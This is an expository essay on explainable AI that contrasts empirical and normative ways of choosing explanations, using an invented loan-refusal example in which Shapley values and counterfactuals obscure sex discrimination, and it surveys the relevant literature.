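# Empirical and normative approaches to explaining machine-learning decisions

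## How a machine decision is explained, and two ways to choose the explanation

Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) try to explain why a machine-learning system produced a particular output. Such a system turns inputs into outputs using a rule that was fitted to past cases rather than written by hand. Banks use these systems to decide on loans, employers to screen job applicants, and hospitals to help with diagnosis. The person the system decides about, called the decision subject, often learns little beyond the result.

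People want different things from an explanation. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) point out in *Explaining Explanations in AI* that a developer asks whether the system works as intended, while a decision subject is more likely to ask "Am I being treated fairly?" or what to do differently next time. An explanation that answers one of these questions may not answer the others. A single decision usually has many possible explanations, and the organisation that made the decision usually chooses which one the decision subject gets.

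There are two broad ways to choose an explanation. The empirical approach is to test candidate explanations on people and keep whichever scores best on some desideratum, a property wanted of an explanation, such as whether people understand it, trust it or can act on it. The normative approach is to start from an ethical or legal standard for what the explanation must contain, and keep to it however users react. Both approaches would often lead to the same explanation. The choice between them matters when they would lead to different ones, above all when the decision was unfair and the explanation people like best hides the unfairness.

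### One refused loan

An invented example shows how that can happen. A woman applies to a bank for a loan with a long repayment period. The bank's model estimates the probability that she will default, that is, fail to repay, and the bank refuses every application with an estimate above 0.55. Hold everything else in her file fixed and let only two inputs vary, her recorded sex and the length of the loan. The model then gives four estimates:

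| | Short loan | Long loan |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as male | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Recorded as female | 0.40 | 0.80 |

She is in the bottom right corner, with a risk of 0.80, and the bank refuses her. It would have approved any of the other three. The two inputs also interact, because being recorded as female adds 0.10 to the risk of a short loan and 0.30 to the risk of a long one.

Anyone can read a whole two-input model off a table, but real models are too complicated for this. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) count 941 adjustable weights in even a toy neural network with two layers of 20 units, and people learn little from looking at them. So the bank can either use a simpler model or explain the complicated one from the outside.

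A transparent model is simple enough that its own rule can serve as the explanation. The classic case is a scoring system, which Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines as a sparse linear model with integer coefficients. It is a short list of conditions, each worth a whole number of points. One of her examples estimates the risk that a released prisoner will be arrested again within three years. It has five conditions, each worth plus or minus one point, and the total runs from −1 (a risk of 11.9%) to 4 (95.3%).

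Suppose the bank used a table that adds 1 point if the applicant is recorded as female and 2 points if the loan is long. The bank refuses applications with 3 points or more. This gives the same four decisions as the model above. The woman can see from the table that being recorded as female added a point, and that she would have got the loan without that point.

The table reproduces the decisions but not the risks, because adding separate contributions cannot capture the interaction. Here 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20 add up to 0.60, not 0.80. More important, the table explains her refusal only if the bank uses it to decide. If the bank runs the complicated model and then makes the table to imitate it, the table may match the model's outputs but misdescribe how the model reached them. Rudin describes a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race, so a fairly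 accurate imitation could attribute a predicted arrest to the person being black, even though the model never uses race.

**Shapley values.** When a model is too complex to read directly, a separate method can produce an explanation after the decision, called a post-hoc explanation. One of the most common kinds uses Shapley values, which come from the branch of game theory that studies how to divide the proceeds of cooperation. A Shapley value is an input's share of the difference between this prediction and a baseline prediction. Here the baseline is the prediction for a man with a short loan, 0.30, so the Shapley values divide a difference of 0.50 among the inputs.

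The method starts at the baseline, switches the inputs to the woman's own values one at a time, and notes how much each switch moves the prediction. The order matters, so the method goes through every order and takes the average:

- Sex first, then loan length: sex moves the estimate from 0.30 to 0.40, a change of 0.10. Loan length then moves it from 0.40 to 0.80, a change of 0.40.
- Loan length first, then sex: loan length moves the estimate from 0.30 to 0.50, a change of 0.20. Sex then moves it from 0.50 to 0.80, a change of 0.30.

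Sex therefore gets (0.10 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.20, and loan length gets (0.40 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.30. Together they make up the 0.50. For any number of inputs the formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr)$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is the set that the method has already switched, $f(S)$ is the prediction at that point, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in $S$ come before input $i$. With two inputs every fraction is one half. With dozens of inputs the number of orders explodes, and software takes a sample of them instead.

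*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the method that made Shapley values popular in this field. The paper showed that only one way of sharing out a prediction meets three conditions: the shares must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more or just as much. These conditions determine the shares only once somebody has chosen a baseline. Lundberg and Lee use the average prediction over the data, but a bank could also compare the woman with other women. If the baseline is a woman with a short loan and a prediction of 0.40, sex makes no difference, so an equally correct calculation gives sex 0 and loan length the full difference of 0.40.

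These values also cannot show what happens when one input changes alone, because they divide the interaction between the two inputs. The model puts a man with the same loan at 0.50, and the bank approves him. But someone who reads that sex contributed 0.20 will naturally subtract it from the applicant's 0.80, get 0.60, and wrongly conclude that the bank would have refused a man too. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that the underlying problem is that such weights explain a prediction, whereas the applicant wants to know about a decision. It gives an example with three inputs in which the input with the largest Shapley value, 10 against 6 and 6, has no effect on the decision, because the score is already past the threshold whenever that input could add to it.

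Computing the values on the decision itself doesn't solve this problem. In the loan example, sex and loan length would then get 0.5 each, and changing either one would have been enough for approval. If a harsher bank refused anyone who is female or wants a long loan, the values would again be 0.5 each, but the applicant would have to change both to be approved.

A **counterfactual explanation** is a statement of what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In the standard example, from Wachter and colleagues, a bank denied a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000. Neither the reader nor whoever computes the explanation needs to know how the model works internally, because it can be computed by feeding the model altered inputs. The bank can also give the explanation without publishing its model.

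Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the definition exact. A counterfactual explanation is a set of inputs such that changing all of them flips the decision, while changing any smaller part of the set does not. For one refusal in their own credit data they list three such sets: the size of the loan, the applicant's income, and her or his credit scores. The woman in the invented example has two:

- With a short loan, the bank would have approved her (0.40).
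- Had the file recorded her as male, the bank would have approved her (0.50).

The obvious choice is for the bank to send the explanation she can use. Fernández-Loría and colleagues build this preference into their search by assigning a cost to each change, and an infinite cost to changing gender. They reason, soundly, that a man warned of a high risk of heart attack gains nothing from hearing that a woman would not have got the warning, but he can change his daily habits.

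Under the same filter, the woman reads only that the bank would have approved a shorter loan. That is true and may well help her, but it gives her no reason to suspect that the bank would have approved the same long loan for a man. Wachter and colleagues state that if a counterfactual changes a person's race, then the person's treatment depended on race, but if it leaves race alone, nothing follows about whether race mattered. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would help her only if somebody made sure that the one about sex was included.

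Even the practical advice assumes that the applicant can make the suggested change. Repaying the same sum over a shorter period raises the monthly instalments, so if the model also uses instalments, she cannot shorten the period and keep everything else fixed. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists several easily overlooked conditions, including that a change in an input must correspond to something a person can do. It also argues that explanations which single out a few inputs give the decision maker unchecked power.

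The bank can truthfully tell her that sex accounts for 0.20 of her extra risk, that a shorter loan would have been approved, or that a man would have got the loan. The first explanation shows that sex played a part but not that it was decisive. The second helps her decide what to do next, and the third gives her grounds for a complaint. Because all three are true, the bank needs some other rule for choosing among them.

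### A normative view and a pragmatic view

*Normative vs Pragmatic* (Eiband, Schneider and Buschek, 2018), a short position paper from LMU Munich, was an early attempt in interface design to compare two such rules. On the normative view, people have a right to explanations, and an organisation may use an intelligent system only if it can adequately explain the system's reasoning, even if this means giving up a system that works better. On the pragmatic view, opacity is a usability problem because people who cannot follow a system misuse it or stop using it, and explanations are meant to help them use it well.

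The paper derives seven design dimensions from this difference, and the three most important are the goal, the level of detail and the place in the workflow. A normative explanation is meant to give readers a comprehensive understanding, however long that takes. It is also meant to create what the paper calls "background trust", the reassurance of knowing that an explanation is there for anyone who wants it. A pragmatic explanation is meant to give just enough understanding for effective use. The other two dimensions follow from these goals. A normative explanation is highly detailed and can sit on a separate help page that people open before or after their main task, if at all. A pragmatic explanation gives an economical overview, in small pieces inside the task itself.

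For the refused loan, the normative design would be a long page on the bank's website about how its credit model works, and the pragmatic design would be a line beside the refusal saying that the loan was too long. Eiband and colleagues have the normative explanation describe the algorithm in general and leave individual cases to the pragmatic one. The applicant might therefore learn from the long page that the model uses sex as an input, but not how her sex affected her application.

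The paper concludes that the two views are compatible. The right to an explanation is the "must have", a minimum that holds even if the explanation is clumsy to use, and good design then puts explanations where users find them helpful. This seems right as long as the two compete only for space on a screen, and a bank can certainly publish the page and send the line. But the combination may not protect anyone when the line leaves out what the page discloses. Eiband and colleagues expect very few users to seek out explanations detached from their task, and a woman who already has a plausible reason for her refusal has less cause than most to look further. The paper bases its case on design experience and earlier literature, and reports no test of how people behave when both kinds of explanation are available.

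### The "empirical turn"

*Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) starts from the problem, which XAI researchers widely acknowledge, that what counts as a good explanation depends on who is asking, why, and in what situation. Because engineers can't define a good explanation in general, they increasingly test several on end users and keep the one that does best on the chosen criteria. Jean-Marie John-Mathews, a researcher at Université Paris-Saclay, compares this to the trial and error against data used in machine learning itself. This approach defines a good explanation as the one with the best measured effects on users, and he calls the shift towards this definition the empirical turn.

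The pragmatic view of Eiband and colleagues is similar to the empirical turn, but it concerns the purpose of an explanation, and a designer can hold it while relying on guidelines and good judgement, without measuring anything. The empirical turn concerns the procedure for deciding which explanation is good. That procedure works for any desideratum a firm chooses to measure, including satisfaction and trust, which may have little to do with using a system well.

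John-Mathews changes the normative side even more. He holds that a good explanation of a discriminatory decision should reveal the discrimination, whatever the reader's education and whatever technical method produced the explanation. Length and detail are irrelevant to this standard. The sentence "had you been a man, we would have approved the loan" meets it, while a forty-page description of the credit model can fail. Eiband and colleagues expect the empirical and normative views to fit together, but John-Mathews expects them to conflict, because readers' reactions vary with context and the ethical principle is not supposed to. He tested this claim in a survey experiment with 800 people.

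The empirical approach treats whichever explanation scores best in user tests as the best one. The normative approach can also involve user tests, but they check whether an explanation meets a standard that was set independently of the tests. For example, if a regulator required that refused applicants be able to recognise discrimination from their explanation, somebody would have to show explanations to applicants and see whether they recognise it.

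### Two meanings of "empirical performance"

The word "empirical" causes a second confusion, because XAI researchers also use it for experiments that involve no people. The usual terms come from *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), which distinguishes three ways to evaluate an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation tests it with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation gives ordinary people simplified tasks, in which they choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from the explanation, or say what would have to change to get a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and scores the explanation on a formal proxy for quality, such as how few inputs it mentions.

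An explanation can therefore "perform well empirically" because people did well with it or liked it, or because it scored well on a technical test, such as how accurately it describes what the model computes. Neither result implies the other. For example, the shorter-loan message passes the simplest technical check, since the model does approve the altered application, but the bank can't infer from this what applicants will think of the message. In the contrast between empirical and normative approaches, "empirical" refers to effects on people.

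In that sense, the published literature has taken much less of an "empirical turn" than the phrase suggests. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a professional librarian to collect 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability. Only 253 contained terms that suggested human involvement in the evaluation, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, reported some kind of human study. The search will miss studies described in other terms, though hardly enough to change the picture. The count also leaves out unpublished tests that banks and software firms run on their own customers, where John-Mathews expects the selection to happen.

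Some recent methods use the user's preferences to choose the explanation. *PREF-XAI* (2026) explains a neural network's decision with if–then rules that fit the case. The user ranks a few sample rules. The method then finds which weightings of its quality criteria are compatible with that ranking and uses them to rank all the candidate rules. A user who dislikes the result can supply more preferences and run it again.

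## The case for choosing explanations by testing them on people

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that researchers mean different things when they call a model interpretable. Some mean that a person could work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, others that every input and weight makes sense on its own, and others only that the system can give a useful account of its output afterwards. A model can be interpretable in one sense but not in another. Each weight in a linear model may make sense, for example, but nobody can work through the whole model if it has thousands of inputs, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Lipton concludes that anyone who claims a model is interpretable must define the term, and that anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation should state its objective and show evidence that it achieves it.

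The objective also depends on the reader, since developers and decision subjects ask different questions. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) treat interpretability as a latent property, which nobody can set or observe directly. A designer can change things that may influence it, such as how many inputs the user sees, and measure things it may influence, such as whether the user notices the model's mistakes. They think user behaviour, not the modeller's intuition, should define what counts as interpretable.

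If proponents of the empirical approach are right, finding the best explanation requires testing the candidates on people, not just examining them.

### From desiderata to a winner

For the bank in the invented example, the procedure would go like this:

1. The bank decides who the audience is, what readers should be able to do, and which desiderata to measure.
2. It drafts several candidate explanations of the same decision.
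3. It assigns people to the candidates at random, so that any systematic difference between the groups comes from the explanations.
4. It scores each person on the chosen desiderata.
5. It keeps the candidate with the highest average score, preferably after a second test on new people, because the winner of a close contest may just have been lucky.

In symbols, the bank is looking for

$$e^* = \arg\max_{e \in E}\; \mathbb{E}_{u \sim A}\bigl[s_T(u,e)\bigr]$$

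where $E$ is the set of candidates, $A$ is the audience, $u$ is a person drawn from it, and $s_T(u,e)$ is that person's score on task $T$ after reading explanation $e$. The bank can't observe the expected score, so it uses the average in each group as an estimate. The best explanation $e^*$ is therefore always the best for a particular audience and task. If either changes, the winner may change too.

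With more than one desideratum, the bank also has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose it tests two messages from the loan example, one about the shorter loan and one about recorded sex. It asks readers what they could change to get the loan, and whether a man with the same file would have got it. These are invented results:

| Message | Correct about what to change | Correct about the man |
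|---|---|---|
| "With a short loan, we would have approved you" | 90% | 20% |
| "Had your file recorded you as male, we would have approved you" | 30% | 95% |

Suppose the bank gives the question about changes a weight of $w$ and the question about the man a weight of $1-w$. The shorter-loan message then scores higher when $90w + 20(1-w) > 30w + 95(1-w)$, or $w > 5/9$. The experiment supplies the four percentages but doesn't determine what $w$ should be. A defender of testing can fairly reply that the bank has to choose a message anyway, and that writing down its weights at least lets others inspect and criticise the choice.

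### Real tasks, simplified tasks and proxies

Testing is expensive, and cheaper tests are less like the situation in which the explanation will be used. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three kinds of evaluation, ordered by this trade-off.

An **application-grounded evaluation** of a program that gives pupils homework hints measures whether they do better in a later exam. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend human-written explanations as a baseline, since a machine's explanation may be better than none but worse than a teacher's. They list "less discrimination" among the outcomes that such a test could measure, and they imagine a collection of loan discrimination cases in which the system's output has to help a lawyer. So a bank or a regulator could score explanations by how well they help people detect unfair treatment.

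In one common form of **human-grounded evaluation**, people try to find the difference between a model's true output and a corrupted version. Someone who can't find it has probably not understood the model. This kind of test is relatively cheap and suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure.

A developer who uses **functionally-grounded evaluation** might show that a new method produces shorter lists of rules than an older one with the same accuracy. This is an improvement only if shorter lists help readers. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies such as length mainly for types of model that someone has already tested on people, but also for immature methods and for cases where an experiment on people would be unethical.

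### When designers guess wrong

The best evidence for the empirical approach comes from experiments in which sensible expectations turned out false. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four such experiments, with 3,800 people in total, and published their hypotheses before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of the same New York City apartments. Four groups had help from a linear model that used either two or eight inputs and either displayed or hid its weights. A fifth group had no model. The four versions of the model gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so any difference between the groups that used them had to come from how the model looked.

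After ten practice apartments, each person saw twelve more. For each one, they guessed what price the model would predict ($u_m$), saw its actual prediction ($m$), and then gave their own estimate of the price ($u_a$). The difference $|m-u_m|$ measures how badly the person understood the model, and $|m-u_a|$ measures how far they deviated from its prediction. Ten of the twelve apartments were ordinary. The last was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000 regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced this apartment far too high.

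As expected, people who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. They also said they were slightly more confident in it, but they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights followed theirs. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how closely the two groups followed their models, so it would probably have detected a big effect.

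More surprisingly, people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake on the three-bathroom apartment less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to ordinary American levels. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display gave people so much to read that they overlooked the odd apartment. In the last experiment, they showed some participants a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between visible and hidden weights essentially disappeared.

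Inspecting the displays would not have revealed this. A model with a few visible weights is close to the scoring systems that Rudin recommends, and most designers would expect it to help users catch errors. The experiments found a drawback that the designers hadn't foreseen and then tested a remedy. However, the participants were lay people taking advice about apartments, not the subjects of the model's decision. A refused borrower reading about her own case may behave differently. No version of the model was best on every measure, either. Participants who saw the simplest visible model were best at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than other participants did, and they were worse at catching a serious mistake than those who couldn't see the weights.

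### What people expect of an explanation

Testing explanations on people can only identify the best of the candidates that researchers thought to include. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2018) argues that XAI researchers mostly rely on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, when they could draw on decades of work in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He surveyed over 250 publications from those fields. He also thinks that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a lay reader, a situation he describes as "the inmates running the asylum".

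Explanations are contrastive. People usually ask why something happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. Suppose the woman's brother got the same loan with a file identical to hers except for recorded sex. If she asks why the bank approved him and refused her, only her recorded sex answers the question. If the bank approved her for a short loan last year, she may ask what is different this time, and the answer is the length of the loan. A bank that writes its messages in advance has to guess the foil, and that guess determines which of the true explanations the applicant receives.

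People also rarely want the complete cause of an event. They select one or two causes from a very large number, which supports giving short explanations rather than publishing every weight of a neural network. But Miller says that cognitive biases influence this selection. An explanation that selects causes the way people do will probably feel natural, and it may leave out what people tend to overlook.

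Finally, explanations are social. One person passes knowledge to another, often in conversation, and fits the explanation to what she thinks the listener already knows and believes. A bank can't do this in a refusal letter, because it doesn't know what the applicant believes and the applicant can't ask a follow-up question. Testing the letter on people like the applicant is one way for the bank to find out what they already assume.

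Miller also found that people find causes more helpful than probabilities in explanations. A statistical generalisation, such as "people with long loans default more often", tends to leave them unsatisfied unless they also hear why it holds. These findings give designers good reasons to test some candidate explanations before others. But most of the research is about people explaining things to each other, so a bank would still have to check whether the findings hold for its own letters.

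### Understanding without the whole truth

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that explanations should aim at understanding, which has a looser connection to truth. The traditional philosophical view that a scientific explanation must be true seems to leave little room for choosing explanations by their effects, but scientists often understand a phenomenon through idealised models that they know to be literally false. Páez thinks simplified models of a neural network can work the same way. He also argues that what counts as understanding depends on the person. A parole officer who uses a risk score does not need a computer scientist's grasp of the system, so developers should fit the explanation to the officer's knowledge and interests.

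One objection is that complexity doesn't make anything unexplainable. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, whom Páez criticises in *Axe the X in XAI*, argue that a list of every weight and connection in a network, together with the input, would explain the output just as natural laws and starting conditions explain a physical event. Páez answers that such a list contains no general laws, and that nobody could verify it because many different settings of the weights would produce equally good models. The second point seems wrong for a bank that runs its own model, since it can read the weights. But an applicant who received the list would still not know why the bank refused her, so understanding is a separate goal from a complete and true description.

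In the same chapter Páez defines a person's understanding of a system by how successfully the person uses it. Experimenters can measure this, and the definition fits doctors and parole officers well, but it fits a refused applicant less well because she doesn't use the bank's model at all. Somebody has to decide whether success for her means getting a loan next time or recognising that she has grounds for a complaint. Páez also rejects a purely functional account of understanding as inadequate to the goals of XAI, and he warns that trust depends partly on a person's interests, resources and aversion to risk. A low trust score may therefore reflect how much the reader stands to lose, regardless of the explanation's quality.

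Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defends explanations that people can understand but that leave out most of the model. He argues that to judge whether a decision was justified, a person often needs only a brief explanation that lets them predict what the system would do with other inputs. When a city council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority, not how the councillors' brains produced the decision. The human brain is at least as hard to interpret as a neural network, so if people accept such explanations from officials, Zerilli sees no general reason to demand more from a machine that does the same job.

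Zerilli's clearest example is a network that was supposed to distinguish wolves from huskies but did so by detecting snow in the background. The explanation "there was snow in the picture, so the network classified the animal as a wolf" leaves out almost everything the network computed, but it is enough to reject the classification as unjustified. Zerilli accepts that some cases need more detail, such as when engineers have to repair a malfunction. A system may also rely on a baffling correlation, such as one between asthma and recovery from pneumonia, which makes sense only once we know that doctors treat asthmatics with pneumonia more aggressively.

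Zerilli requires an explanation to help people predict decisions, which is easy to test and much stricter than requiring readers to approve of the explanation. How strict it is depends on the pass mark. He asks for predictions significantly better than chance and at least as accurate as those people can make from the reasons human officials give. Suppose the woman in the loan example takes her message to mean that the bank refuses long loans and approves short ones. This rule gets three of the four cases in the model's table right, which is better than chance. But it gets the man with the long loan wrong, and his is the only case that would show her that sex made the difference. Unless a test specifically checks such cases, an explanation can pass by predicting most decisions while missing the discrimination.

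Zerilli also argues that machine-learning systems have no ulterior motives, so nobody has to worry about whether their reasons are sincere. This may be true of the model, but the bank decides which of the possible reasons to send, and it has an interest in avoiding complaints.

### Persuasion as the goal

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, Páez and Zerilli all want explanations to help people use a system or judge its decisions. *Horses For Courses* (Stumpf, 2019) goes further, proposing that explanations for some systems should aim mainly for users' trust and satisfaction, with understanding secondary. Stumpf calls this "persuasive engagement" and limits it to everyday, low-risk systems. Such systems may not need explanations for safety, but users still want them when something unexpected happens.

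Stumpf's example is an app that controls home heating. Users were often puzzled when the heating came on before the time they had set. The decision to pre-heat depends on seven inputs, including the weather forecast, the price of energy and how quickly the house warms up. Stumpf builds the explanation like an argument, with some data, a conclusion, and a reason that connects them. The designer picks a reason that the intended users will find agreeable. Earlier research had found that users wanted reasons about comfort and cost, so the app displays a message that it is heating early to make the house comfortable by morning and, where it applies, that heating now is better value. The screen also lists the inputs, and users can open graphs of their values for more detail.

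This design seems reasonable for a heating system. A bad decision does little harm, the user can override it, and few people want to study how the system reached it. But Stumpf only proposes the design and leaves its validation to future work, so the case for it rests on argument and earlier user research.

Her restriction to low-risk systems is also a judgement about when persuasion is acceptable, and the testing procedure does not enforce it. A bank could replace $s_T$ in the formula with trust and run the same experiment on refused borrowers. Lipton, whose paper is the starting point for much of the case for testing, warned early that developers who optimise post-hoc explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands may produce plausible but misleading ones, intentionally or not. He compared this to admissions and hiring decisions in which praise for an applicant's "leadership" or "originality"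 often disguises discrimination by race or gender.

### How often anyone runs the test

The share of XAI papers that report a study with people is probably higher than the 0.7% that Suh and colleagues counted, and may well be many times higher. They searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", but not for "user study", a very common name for this kind of research. They also cite smaller surveys based on looking at papers individually. In one, Nauta and colleagues found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences had evaluated a method with users. In another, 8 of 25 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, included user testing. Most papers in each of these surveys had no such test.

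The search found papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like user feedback or evaluation, so these were the papers most likely to contain a test. Even so, 109 of the 237 relevant papers reported no study with people. Some claimed that their method was explainable by design and so needed no test. Others compared their method's output with labels people had supplied earlier, which doesn't show whether anybody understands the explanation.

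Many of the studies that did take place were weak. Thirteen of the 128 didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many recruited college students to judge tools meant for doctors or pilots. Suh and colleagues also found many that asked participants only whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them compare the new method with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Developers who use tests like these are choosing the explanations people approve of, and the tests are much less careful than the measurements made by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

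The figures therefore support the complaint that researchers rely too much on intuition. They don't rule out the empirical turn that John-Mathews describes, because researchers could adopt a new definition of a good explanation well before they change their practice. The survey can't show whether testing has become more common, because it gives only one total for the whole decade. Even among the eleven papers that cited an earlier article by Miller and two colleagues criticising the lack of testing, five reported no test of their own.

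## The case for explanations that people are owed

A bank can run a user test to learn which refusal letter applicants understand best or like most, but the test can't establish what the bank owes them. Philosophers and legal scholars who study this question start from a claim that the person subject to a decision has against the decision maker, then work out what someone would have to know for the decision maker to honour that claim.

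### Looking after one's own interests

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) begins with Kafka's *The Trial*, in which Josef K. is executed without learning what crime he was accused of. He couldn't have followed the rules because he didn't know them, and he couldn't appeal because he didn't know what to contest. Vredenburgh thinks opaque algorithms put people in a similar position. Washington, D.C., for example, used a complex, proprietary model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

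She calls what these people lack informed self-advocacy. It consists of three abilities: putting one's interests to the people who make the rules (representation), planning one's own behaviour around the rules (agency), and getting mistakes and unfairness corrected (accountability). Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. A right is a limit on a decision maker's discretion. It has to protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, protect it better than the alternatives would, and come at a cost that nobody could reasonably reject.
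2. Informed self-advocacy is such an interest wherever people can't avoid an institution whose officials have power over them. Without it, the institution is neither fair nor legitimate.
3. Opaque rules threaten it, whether an algorithm or a bureaucracy applies them.
4. Explanations protect it better than other kinds of information, at a tolerable cost.
5. Decision makers in these institutions therefore have a duty to explain.

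The second premise applies to a bank where people need credit to carry out their plans in life. The fourth premise is easier to doubt, since evidence that something went wrong is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh replies with the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs that he was qualified for and got none of them. He learned from a friend that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father filed a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and most people with such limited evidence would have done nothing. Likewise, an applicant who hears that she lost a job because of her credit score can't challenge the employer's reason until she knows what it was. She probably doesn't know that the employer took the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that credit scores are a doubtful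 sign of it.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for two kinds of explanation. For representation and accountability, people need a normative explanation, which gives the rule and the main reasons in its favour. For agency, they need a causal explanation, which gives the rule and general facts about what causes the outcome it rewards, such as what helps borrowers to repay. A counterfactual explanation of the model differs from both. "With a short loan, we would have approved you" shows the woman in the invented example a way past this particular model, but she can't tell from it why the bank has the rule or whether it is a good one.

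One objection is that an explanation simple enough for everybody may be too vague to use, while one tailored to each applicant would be very expensive. Vredenburgh proposes a high-level description of the rules, plus free experts who help people use it, as caseworkers do in welfare offices. Her best example is an Australian government program that looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Seasonal workers earn nothing in some fortnights, so the program sent many of them mistaken debt notices. Once people knew the general method, they could contest their own notices without anyone explaining the individual calculation.

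That worked because the published description contained the fault. A bank could instead publish a high-level description of its rules that mentions loan length and income but not sex. Vredenburgh accepts that a simplified account can create an illusion of understanding, and for high-stakes decisions about harms or entitlements she would forbid procedures so opaque that people can't learn how to comply. The free experts may help more here, because an adviser who sees hundreds of refusals can notice that the bank refuses women but accepts similar men, which no applicant could see from her own letter.

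### Respect for the person decided about

A judge who decides on bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she is completely open about it. In *What we owe to decision-subjects*, Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) use this example to argue that decision makers have duties other than disclosure. They accept that lenders have a duty to disclose, which US law recognises, but doubt that most other decision makers do. They think a duty of due consideration applies much more widely. It requires deciding in a way that responds properly to the person's moral claims on how the decision is made.

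Some of these claims concern accuracy. An innocent defendant has a claim to go free, so a court must use methods that keep the risk of error low. But even a very accurate method can breach other duties, so the bank can't justify an opaque model just by showing that it predicts best. Grant and colleagues imagine a defendant with a long criminal record whose neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused his crimes and that surgeons have removed it. A risk score that leaves out this testimony would still rate him as high risk. A judge who followed the score alone would treat him unfairly, however well it predicts on average.

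The duty that matters most for the refused loan is to set aside morally inadmissible evidence, which means deciding as one would have without it. Suppose women with long loans did default more often in the bank's past data. The estimate of 0.80 may then be a good prediction, but the bank still must not hold the woman's sex against her.

Opaque models make this duty hard to keep. They are very good at exploiting any correlation that improves their predictions, and the data usually contain traces of sex and race even after someone deletes those columns. Amazon abandoned a hiring model that had learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Users of an opaque model often can't find out which features it relies on, so they run a serious risk of unknowingly using inadmissible evidence. Grant and colleagues conclude that decision makers often have a strong reason to avoid such models,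 though other reasons can outweigh it.

On this argument, the bank's own staff need an explanation first. They have to be in a position to know the rules the model applies, including rare ones. Grant and colleagues imagine a model that rates anyone named Aloysius as extremely likely to reoffend. A summary of how the model generally works would leave this rule out because it affects almost nobody, yet the rule gives a court a reason not to use the model. Their standard may therefore be stricter than Vredenburgh's, which a high-level description can satisfy. It is weaker in another way, because it doesn't by itself oblige the bank to write to the applicant. If the staff found that the model took sex into account, they would have to stop using it that way, even if they wrote the applicant a frank letter about it.

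### Judging whether the rule is defensible

Selbst and Barocas (2018), as summarised by Grant and colleagues, name three aims behind the popular demand for explanations. Two, respecting people as persons and helping them find their way through the process, are close to the grounds already described. The third is to let people and their representatives assess whether the process is fair and legal.

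This third aim calls for a different kind of explanation, because whether a rule is defensible depends partly on why people adopted it and what they use it for, and a description of the model's calculations includes neither. Selbst and Barocas conclude that an institution serves these aims better by disclosing how it uses the model and how people decided to build it that way, including their subjective choices, than by explaining how the model works.

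*Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh, 2019) gives the example of Nora, a competent job applicant whom an algorithm rejects. If replacing staff is expensive, the company may have defined a good employee as one who is likely to stay for a long time, and had the algorithm predict that. Nora could receive a complete list of the features that counted against her and still not learn that the company had made this choice, which may be what she most wants to dispute.

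The bank made a similar choice when it set its limit at 0.55. With the same model and a limit of 0.45, it would have refused both long loans (0.50 for the man and 0.80 for the woman) and approved both short ones (0.30 and 0.40). Sex would still have affected the estimates, but not the decisions. So the woman lost her loan because of both her sex and the limit that somebody at the bank picked. No explanation of the model's estimates would include that person's reasons for picking it.

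### What produced a decision and what justifies it

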